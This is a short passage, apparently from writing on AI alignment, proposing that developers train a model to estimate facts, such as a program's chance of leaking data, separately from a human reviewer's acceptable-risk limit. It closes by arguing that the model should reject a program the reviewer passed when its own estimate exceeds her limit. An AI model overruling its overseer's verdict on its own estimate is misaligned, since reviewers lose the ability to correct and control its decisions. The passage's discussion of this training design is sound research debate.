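Many judgements combine facts with values. A reviewer who rejects a program as unsafe may be estimating its chance of leaking data and comparing that with the highest chance she would accept. If she gives only a verdict, the student can't tell which part to correct. Developers could ask her for her estimate and her limit separately, much as Lang and Forré separate an evaluator's beliefs from her values. They could then train the student to estimate the chance of a leak from records of what programs did, and compare its estimate with her limit, which training would leave unchanged. If her limit is 1 per cent and the student finds that a program she passed has a 5 per cent chance of a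 leak, the student should use its own estimate with her limit and reject the program.
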